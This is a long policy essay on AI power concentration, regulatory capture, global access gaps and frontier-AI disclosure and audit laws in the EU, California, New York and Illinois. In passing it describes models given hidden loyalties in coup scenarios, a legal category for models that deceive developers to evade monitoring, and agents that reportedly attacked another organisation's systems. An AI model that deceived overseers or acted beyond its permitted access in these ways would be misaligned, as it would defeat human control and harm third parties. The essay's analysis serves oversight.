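Even if restricting access to AI models concentrates power, publishing their weights may not disperse it, as David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). Anyone can download an open model, but very few organisations have the computing power, data and labour to build a comparable one. People who build products on open models often still depend on large companies for cloud computing and development tools. A large company can also benefit from openness, because outside programmers improve its software for free and get used to working with it.

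The cost of hardware also contributes to inequality. A laboratory that has to pay a host to run a large open model can use the model but cannot compete with its developer.

However, publishing weights can protect users even if it doesn't create new competitors. People who hold a copy of the weights don't depend on the developer to keep their data private or their model available, so the developer has less power over them. A ban on open weights would remove that protection. Howard's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis because publication leaves most of the industry's concentration in place, but Widder, Whittaker and West don't show in their reply that restriction is harmless.

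The power argument is also much stronger for some restrictions than for others. The safety agenda created a divide between Anthropic's approved customers and everyone else, but the more basic divide between the company and its customers would probably exist anyway, because Anthropic would probably have kept its weights private regardless. A legal ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would have a far larger effect, because it would stop companies that want to publish theirs.

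### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the body that is supposed to regulate it. Howard thought a licensing board for frontier AI would be an obvious target, since it would decide who could build the technology. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) described the lobbying for licences as itself a form of capture. Its authors, Narayanan and Kapoor, expected licences to give AI companies even more power in policy debates, because the companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

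Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that the closed approach of the major developers resembles rent-seeking, the economic term for making money by obtaining favourable rules at the public's expense. Their criticism covers lobbying and the monopolising of training data as well as regulation, so much of it would also apply to developers with no interest in catastrophic risk.

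The American record up to December 2026 doesn't fit well with the claim that safety rules protect established developers by burdening newcomers more than they burden Anthropic or OpenAI. The executive order that President Trump signed in June ruled out any mandatory licence. The government did restrict some models that month, but they came from the two leading developers. A licensing system would probably have hurt companies that publish model weights the most, and those companies continued to publish them.

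The companies' influence shows more clearly in how weak outside oversight is. Their executives signed a voluntary accord that did not explain how independent evaluation should work, and OpenAI approves the list of employees Apollo can interview. Howard quotes Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford, who asked readers to imagine a bank's chief executive telling Congress that banks should write their own rules against money laundering. Her comparison fits 2026 better than a licensing board that keeps out newcomers. Regulatory capture could still follow if a government later adopted licences.

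Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres distrust the whole project of building very advanced AI. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, examines the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities at or above human level. It traces this pursuit to a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, and connects them to twentieth-century eugenics. It argues that the people pursuing AGI harm marginalised groups and centralise power while using the language of safety to evade accountability. According to TIME, Gebru and Torres also think these ideologies predispose followers to tolerate inequality for the sake of safe AI.

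The history of an idea is poor evidence about a policy's effects. People with overlapping concerns have founded frontier AI companies and campaigned to stop them, and a campaign to ban superintelligence does not obviously help OpenAI gain a monopoly. The charge about accountability is easier to check and has some support. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a lot about their models' dangers but almost nothing about the size and content of their training data, which can make them look more open than they are.

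### Safety researchers who fear concentration

Some of the people most worried about catastrophe share Howard's fear. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI systems could do enough of their work, their refusal would no longer protect the public.

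Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A leader could deploy AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer or an intruder could give a model a hidden loyalty while officials believe it is neutral. A few people could also have sole access to abilities such as hacking, military planning or weapons design. Howard describes a danger similar to the last one, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar respond to it differently. They want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties that can check one another, which doesn't require giving everyone the weights.

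Their analysis suggests that the independence of an approved list's members matters more than their number. Suppose that two governments each give 100 organisations access to a powerful model. One government admits only its own agencies and companies that depend on its contracts, while the other includes courts, opposition legislators and independent evaluators. Only the second list does much to stop the government from abusing the model. A list controlled by the executive branch gives very little protection against abuse by that branch. In June 2026, the Trump administration did not publish detailed criteria when it approved the American organisations that could have access to Mythos 5.

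The disagreement between Howard and these safety researchers is therefore mostly about which holders of power are more dangerous. Wide release gives a capability to criminals as well as to the public. Restricting access to a short list prevents that, but everyone then has to trust the people on it. Neither side can compare the chance of a coup with that of a major attack by outsiders. Adding people to the list lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of an attack, though by less if the new members can defend or oversee systems and have little reason to attack.

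### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". By then, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses extreme risks, the question of extinction had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. The attention argument has three premises:

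1. Public attention, money and legislators' time are limited, so what goes to catastrophe can't go to present harms.
2. Concern about catastrophe has taken a large share of them.
3. Work on catastrophe does little for people whom AI is already harming.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory help each other. They think the two cannot do so when people adopt longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

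Loi and colleagues object to the arithmetic used to weigh extinction risks against present injustice. If a trillion people could live in the future, a research programme that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points saves ten million lives on average, so it beats almost any policy for people alive today. A guess about a tiny change in the probability of an unprecedented event can therefore outweigh any present injustice. They point out that such guesses come from expert opinion, not from counting past events, and that the calculation leaves out rights that nobody may trade away. They also suspect that it favours risks with short, simple causes. Human rights abuses, for example, could weaken democracy until a country cannot respond to disasters, but that chain is hard to model.

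Much of the safety agenda doesn't depend on counting future people. California's law covers disasters far smaller than extinction, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of a present danger. A 1% chance of extinction also amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. People can therefore reject longtermism and still give catastrophic risk a high priority, although they would have less reason to let it override everything else.

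Loi and colleagues also believe that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it costs them nothing now. They reason that if AI stays under control, the profits continue, and if it escapes, profits no longer matter. The claim that this focus costs nothing became less true in 2026, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies still had more to lose from some present-day claims, such as copyright lawsuits.

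Experiments can test part of the attention argument. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present problems. They ran three online studies in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

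Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group.

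| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
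| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some would probably look significant by luck.

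The existential headlines made people more concerned about existential risk but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in February they increased it. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was a 0.42-point drop in concern in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level and did not reappear in the larger June study. The June estimate and its unadjusted p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is compatible with at most a small decline. Still, the May and June results conflict, which calls for more caution than the paper's title suggests.

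Participants in every group of the June study also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found that appeals about extinction had not produced sustained public action, and that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. If extinction messages are this weak, they probably haven't captured the public's attention.

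The experiments are much less informative about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read a handful of headlines once and answered soon afterwards. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, because a rating scale has no fixed total. A foundation's budget is fixed, so money it spends on research into bioweapons can't also go to research into discrimination.

### Money and legislation

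Public worry is only one influence on what governments and foundations do. A few wealthy donors can fund a field that most voters never think about, and a legislator's adviser can affect a bill without changing public opinion. The attention argument could therefore be right about funding and legislation even if it is wrong about public opinion.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also mention OpenAI's grants for controlling superhuman AI and a British alignment fund backed by governments and industry. The $336 million figure comes from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, according to a note in the paper's web edition.

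These sums show that the safety agenda has generous funders, but not that the money was diverted from work on present harms. Showing that would take figures for both kinds of spending over several years, preferably from the same funders. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell Labs, which effective altruists founded, so without AI safety it might have put more of that money into global health than into work on algorithmic discrimination. The people who lost out would then include some of the world's poorest, though not for the reason critics usually give.

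The evidence on legislation is also incomplete. Loi and colleagues describe how an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy through forums in 2023 and 2024. A foundation could influence legislators this way, but the example doesn't show what Heinrich would have done with a different adviser, or that anyone dropped a bill on discrimination.

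Governments acted on present harms while the extinction debate was at its height. Howard's list from July 2023 includes the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an executive order to protect Americans from algorithmic discrimination. The draft EU AI Act combined rules for high-risk uses, such as medicine, with rules for general-purpose models. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords warned against letting exaggerated fears of apocalypse distract policymakers. These examples suggest that concern about extinction didn't take over legislation completely, but they can't show whether the rules on present harms would have been stronger without it.

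The imbalance is clearest in access to developers, because almost all the embedded assessors of 2026 study catastrophic risks. Even there, the safety agenda seems to have added resources very unevenly rather than taken them from someone else. People who study neglected harms are still worse off in relative terms, since policymakers hear more from fields with staff and data.

The premise that work on catastrophe does little for present victims is partly true. Tests of AI models' hacking ability help organisations that criminals are already attacking, and an outside evaluator with access to training records could in principle look for bias as well. But other harms, such as lost freelance work, hardly overlap with the agenda. Hazra and colleagues cite research that found a 21% fall in weekly online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, compared with manual work, and a 17%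 fall for image creation. Bioweapons tests do nothing to address these losses. Hazra and colleagues want AI safety to include them in its scope, which is a more constructive demand than asking people to stop worrying about catastrophe.

### What keeps people in poorer countries from using AI

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises both sides of this debate for neglecting harms in the global South. It gives the example of organised misinformation in Kenya before chatbots existed, and asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy people in the North discuss extinction. The distribution argument develops this complaint with three premises:

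1. Advanced AI gives a real advantage to people who have it.
2. Safety restrictions keep it from people in poorer countries and groups.
3. Those people don't get enough protection in return.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) raises the concern behind the first premise, that people without an AI assistant may fall further behind if assistants help their users learn, find work and deal with officials. The size of this advantage is uncertain and depends on the task. A farmer might gain more from a useful local weather service than from the world's best programming model.

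Most of the evidence on what limits AI use in poorer countries concerns barriers other than safety restrictions. Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal* reports Microsoft figures for 2025, which put the number of AI users at more than 1.2 billion. Adoption in richer countries was about double that in poorer ones, and nearly half the world's people lacked the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity. Microsoft sells AI and cloud services, so it benefits when governments see infrastructure as the problem, but people without electricity can't use AI at home, whatever release policy developers adopt.

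Computing capacity is even more unequal. Brookings reports that only 32 countries have specialised AI data centres, and that Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. They have over a quarter of the world's people, so their capacity per person is roughly a twelfth of the rest of the world's. This gap matters more for building AI than for using it. A student in Ghana can use a model that runs in Europe, but a Ghanaian company that wants to train its own model has to rent foreign machines.

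Data charges can make even a simple question expensive. Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* describes an AI service that answers teachers' questions through WhatsApp in Sierra Leone. An ordinary web search there uses about 2.5 megabytes, while an answer from the service uses less than one kilobyte. By making existing knowledge cheaper to reach, the service probably helped those teachers more than access to Mythos would have.

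Besides infrastructure, a clinic or ministry needs people who can choose, adapt and maintain a system. *Closing the Adoption Gap* (Kapur and Rosenberg, 2026) uses interviews, surveys and case studies to examine what helps and hinders adoption in the global South. It emphasises scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions, and considers the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it more consequential than progress at the frontier. The Atlantic Council similarly argues that the next billion users need practical infrastructure more than new breakthroughs. It lists work needed to turn a good demonstration into a reliable service, such as procurement, staff training and preparing for failures.

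Organisations that want to build AI face higher barriers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes computing, good datasets and technical talent as scarce and expensive. Hazra and colleagues add that hospitals and farms in low-income countries often lack digital records, so developers there have less local data for training. Language is also a barrier, since a model that handles Amharic badly is a poor tutor for many Ethiopian children even if it is free.

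The next table separates these barriers from those that a safety agenda creates.

| Barrier | People it affects most | Likely effect of ending every safety restriction |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable electricity or internet | Households and schools | None |
| Cost of data and subscriptions | Households and small businesses | Very little |
| Scarce computing, data and technical staff | Local developers and universities | Very little |
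| Poor support for local languages | Speakers of smaller languages | Very little |
| Weak institutions | Users of public services | None |
| Export controls | Foreign users and companies | Depends on the government's other security concerns |
| Vetting for hacking and biology functions | Security teams and life scientists | Removes the barrier |
| A ban on powerful open weights, if a government adopted one | Local developers and researchers | Removes the barrier |

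The first five barriers affect far more people than vetting does, so safety restrictions can't explain most of the gap in use between rich and poor countries. But restrictions can still seriously harm a small group, and poverty makes the same rule harder on some applicants than on others. When Anthropic sent most biology questions to a weaker model, a virologist in Nigeria who studied Lassa fever would have lost help that few local colleagues could provide. A security firm in Nairobi may also find it harder than a firm in London to produce the certificates and references that Anthropic requests.

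Restrictions on open weights could do more damage because they would limit who can build AI systems. CSIS's *An Open Door* warns that developing countries risk a new kind of digital colonialism if they can't adapt existing models or make their own. It presents open-source AI as a way to narrow the divide, while acknowledging national security risks. A university that can't afford to train a model from scratch could still fine-tune a small open one for a local language. A rule that covered only the most capable models would still allow this, but the university would fall further behind if the threshold stayed fixed while frontier models improved.

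### Whether people with weak defences gain from restriction

Safety researchers can reply that people who lose access may gain protection. A criminal with a strong hacking model would probably find it easier to attack a hospital with old software and no security staff than a large bank. If poorer countries have more such hospitals, delaying the model's release protects them more than richer ones. They may also lose less from the delay, because fewer of their organisations could have used the model for defence.

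This reply rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and it leaves out what happens when the delay ends. Suppose that approved defenders find 1,000 flaws in widely used software while a model is restricted. By the time a similar open model appears, hospitals in a rich country have repaired 90% of the flaws and hospitals in a poor country 40%, which leaves 100 flaws in the rich hospitals and 600 in the poor ones. Without the restriction, both would have faced attackers with all 1,000 flaws unrepaired. The restriction made both groups safer, but it left the poor hospitals with six times as many flaws as the rich ones.

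Whether the restriction was fair then depends on whether the number of attacks matters more than inequality. Someone who cares mainly about inequality has a reason to object, though helping the slower hospitals install repairs is probably a better remedy than exposing everyone sooner. The example also assumes that hospitals in both countries use the same software and that its makers supply repairs to both.

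The reply is stronger for biological risks. Covid-19 vaccines reached many poor countries later than rich ones, so poor countries could again have the least protection in a new pandemic. If withholding a model prevented an engineered outbreak, people in those countries would benefit without installing anything or appearing on a list. But the evidence that current models help novices engineer an outbreak is weak, so this benefit depends mostly on future models.

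Restricting access also protects weaker countries from only some attackers. It may stop a criminal gang from using a powerful model, but the developer, its approved customers and sometimes government agencies can still use it. Several US agencies were among the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June. A country without access would have to trust that no one with access would use the model against it.

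It matters who decides that poorer countries are safer without a model. A hospital in Lagos may well prefer a delay if it understands the danger, but developers and officials in richer countries have mostly made that choice without asking the people affected. Hazra and colleagues object that rich countries with leading AI companies set the rules while poorer countries struggle to adapt them. Consulting poorer countries would let them weigh the protection against the loss themselves, though it would not guarantee them access.

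## Laws that require disclosure and outside audits

By the end of 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that make large developers disclose information about catastrophic risk. The three American laws share most of their wording, and none gives outsiders a right to test a model, a power the European Commission has had since August.

### California's reasons for requiring disclosure

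In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, and asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Their reasoning, much of which the legislature adopted, runs roughly as follows:

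1. Developers learn things about their models that nobody else knows.
2. The industry has no settled custom of sharing this information, and important areas remain obscure.
3. If the law requires publication to a clear standard, customers and officials can compare companies, and careful developers get credit for their care.
4. A developer may still publish a misleading account, so outside evaluators and employees need to be able to contradict it.
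5. Even good safety policies can't prevent every accident, so the government needs reports of the serious ones.

The third step is the weakest, because publication changes a company's behaviour only if readers can reward or punish the company for what it discloses. Several developers have already weakened their published promises to pause, with little visible penalty.

Bommasani and colleagues identified four areas where the public knew too little: how developers acquire data, how they handle safety and security, how they test models before release, and how those models affect people afterwards. SB 53, the law that followed, deals mainly with safety, security and pre-release testing.

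### What SB 53 makes public

A committee of the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If one Nvidia H100 processor performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need more than nine months to reach that threshold. At the early 2025 price, the processors alone would cost $250 million.

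SB 53 requires any developer above this threshold to report serious incidents to the state and to publish a few basic facts when it releases a model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

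The law covers release to vetted users as well as general sale. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to any outside party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic therefore probably had to publish a risk summary for Mythos Preview even though it didn't release the model to the public. Its 240-page system card went far beyond a summary, but the legal duty may partly explain why the company published anything. Outsiders can't be sure the duty applied, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how much computing power it uses.

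California's SB 53 does not require a public report on a model that the developer uses only internally. The developer must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the state keeps it confidential. If OpenAI used a withheld model such as GPT-6.1 Astra for its own research, the public would have no right under SB 53 to read about its risks.

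SB 53 also makes a developer's promises enforceable. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but it can avoid the penalty by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, but it would have to disclose and explain the change.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
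|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| What the public gets | Summary of training content; summaries of risk reports where needed | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | Same as California, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
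| What only officials get | Technical documents on request; full risk reports; serious incidents | Incidents within 15 days; risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; risks from internal use |
| What developers may keep from the public | Trade secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same as California | Same as California |
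| Outside access to the model | The Commission can demand it; the Code usually requires outside evaluation | None | None | No express right; auditors get necessary materials |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the same company takes in about every 26 minutes. A developer that wanted to hide something important could treat the Californian fine as a small business expense.

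### How New York's bill became weaker

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* lists that bill's maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Developers would have published a redacted safety plan, and the state's attorney general could have read the full version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

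Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the text with California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

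New York kept some improvements on the Californian model. The text introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, whereas Californian law only requires them to describe their approach. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law and can write further rules. Specialist staff with a steady budget may be more useful than a higher maximum fine, because they can ask a company what it left out.

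### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley treats the act as the start of a shift from disclosure to verification.

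The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets out how the audits will work from 1 January 2028. The developer hires an auditor that has employed or contracted experts in frontier AI safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. For security reasons, the developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and forbid copies or notes.

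The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

An audit of this kind mostly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. If a developer's framework commits it to testing whether every new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor should find out if it skips a test. A developer whose framework lets managers choose the tests can run a poor one and still pass. Auditors may notice the weakness, but the act doesn't require them to judge whether the model is safe.

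The developer also keeps a lot of control under the act. It chooses and pays the auditor, and it makes the redactions, although it must explain them as far as security allows. Even the state gets a redacted copy, and officials have no clear right to the full report. The act does not mention private interviews with staff. An auditor can record a developer's lack of cooperation under deviations or methods, but the developer could try to redact that passage.

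### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that could supply people for this work. SB 813, now chapter 179 of that year's statutes (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), sets up a system for the state to approve "independent verification organizations". These would assess AI models, their risks and their safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

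Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois will. California's register could still help settle disagreements in Illinois between developers and their critics about whether an auditor is competent. But it could exclude good evaluators if only large accounting firms can afford to meet the standards.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), an analysis of the January version of SB 813, names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he proposed a similar system in 2025. Under his plan, the government would license several private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

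The protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but it also removes a legal remedy for people harmed by a developer's customers. Competing certifiers may also attract clients by being lenient, which Ball tries to prevent through government oversight. The January version of SB 813 would have created a state commission for AI standards and safety, but the bill's final title mentions only the verification organisations.

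### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers a much larger group of developers. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of the content used to train it and adopt a copyright policy. The developer must also keep technical documents on matters such as the model's design, training and energy use, and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must give a separate set of documents to companies that build products on the model.

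The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers of free, open-source models to prepare technical documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

Developers can sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and prove its compliance another way.

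Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk. They publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out commercially sensitive material. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, with "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues tried to define with their levels AL1 to AL3. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.
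- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

The first exception avoids repeating work for a minor update. The second is easier to abuse. If a developer offers short deadlines and strict control over publication, good evaluators may turn it down, and it may then cite the shortage of evaluators to claim the exception.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

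These powers give officials much deeper access than the public has. A university researcher can't use the act to demand a model's technical documents, and the Commission must protect trade secrets in the information it receives. The researcher's best chance of examining the internals of a closed model is to be appointed as one of the Commission's experts.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September 2026, also calls for independent evaluation. But it is voluntary, so companies can't be fined for ignoring it, and it doesn't specify how evaluation should work. Illinois law, by contrast, sets a deadline for publishing the auditor's findings and bars the developer from making payment depend on them. Still, the accord was signed more than a year before the first Illinois audits will begin, and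 OpenAI linked its agreements with four assessors to it. A voluntary commitment can therefore give assessors access sooner than a law, though the company largely sets the terms.

Before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the White House had issued an executive order meant to limit state laws like it through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reported. The states do offer developers a way to avoid duplicate rules. Illinois, for example, will accept compliance with a federal standard, but only if the standard requires similar incident reports and equally strict audits, and the accord is too vague to qualify.

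### Accidents and warnings from employees

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same way. It can be any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. This does not count if it happens during a test designed to provoke such deception.

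SB 53's bar for reporting is so high that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, one of the year's most serious failures of control, may not have met it. OpenAI's agents attacked another organisation's systems, but there is no sign that they injured anyone. The break-in would fall into the law's last category of reportable incidents only if the agents also deceived OpenAI to evade its controls and the deception raised the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way on whether it met those conditions.

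The reporting duty also doesn't cover a theft of model weights that hurts nobody at first. This is odd for laws focused on catastrophe, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it months later, and early notice would be most useful before anyone died.

SB 53 protects employees who warn about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or about a violation of the law. The protection covers only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

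This could matter to researchers like the three OpenAI dismissed in October. An internal warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor AI agents might qualify for protection, but a conversation with METR would not, because outside evaluators are not on the list. Illinois uses a similar list, while the New York text has no section on whistleblowers. Lawmakers who want audits to work could protect staff who answer an auditor's questions honestly.

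### What becomes public

Supporters of safety legislation claim that it makes developers disclose more. The next table compares what developers did voluntarily with what the laws now require. The figures for voluntary practice come from the 2025 Transparency Index.

| Information | Practice before the laws took effect | New public duty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Most leading American developers published one | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 |
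| Risk tests at release | 4 of 13 companies tested and published in time | Summaries in California, and in New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| Reasons for changing a framework | Up to the developer | Within 30 days in all three states |
| Reasons for redactions | Up to the developer | All three states, as far as security allows |
| Serious incidents | Up to the developer | Anonymous yearly summaries: California from 2027, New York from 2028, Illinois from 2029 |
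| Outside audit report | No general duty | Illinois from 2028, with redactions |
| Training data | Companies earned 15% of the points for size and content | EU summary; a separate Californian law |
| Energy used in training | 2 of 13 companies | None; EU officials can request it |
| Detailed figures on use | No company | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI already do much of what these laws require. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The gain in transparency is larger when a company such as xAI, which earned no points for disclosing risks in 2025, has to publish a summary of its tests. All large developers also may no longer delete a promise quietly or leave a gap in a document unexplained.

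The laws could reduce disclosure by giving company lawyers a reason to remove details, since a company can be penalized for a false statement about catastrophic risk but usually not for a vague one. The states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which should limit this effect. If system cards become much shorter after 2026, companies may have cut back from what they used to disclose voluntarily to the legal minimum.

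### What the laws leave out

The opposite claim is that these laws narrow disclosure to catastrophic risk and to what large developers can handle. Most of the evidence on the American laws supports this. They don't require figures on bias, privacy, jobs or unhealthy attachment to chatbots, and the most useful disclosures on training data come from laws with other aims. SB 53 mentions an existing California requirement to publish documentation on training data, which applies from January 2026 to generative AI offered to the public. The EU's summary of training content serves copyright holders as much as anyone else.

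The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer need not tell the public how its model could cause mass harm in lawful military or intelligence work. People who fear that a government could use AI to concentrate power would want to know about this kind of use. National security is a good reason to keep operational details secret, but it doesn't explain why lawmakers left the whole subject out of the risk assessments.

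The size thresholds narrow the laws further. IBM and Writer, two of the three most transparent companies in the Index, spent far too little on their models to reach 10²⁶ operations. The laws would also not cover a cheap model that harms thousands of people in small ways. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may require another law.

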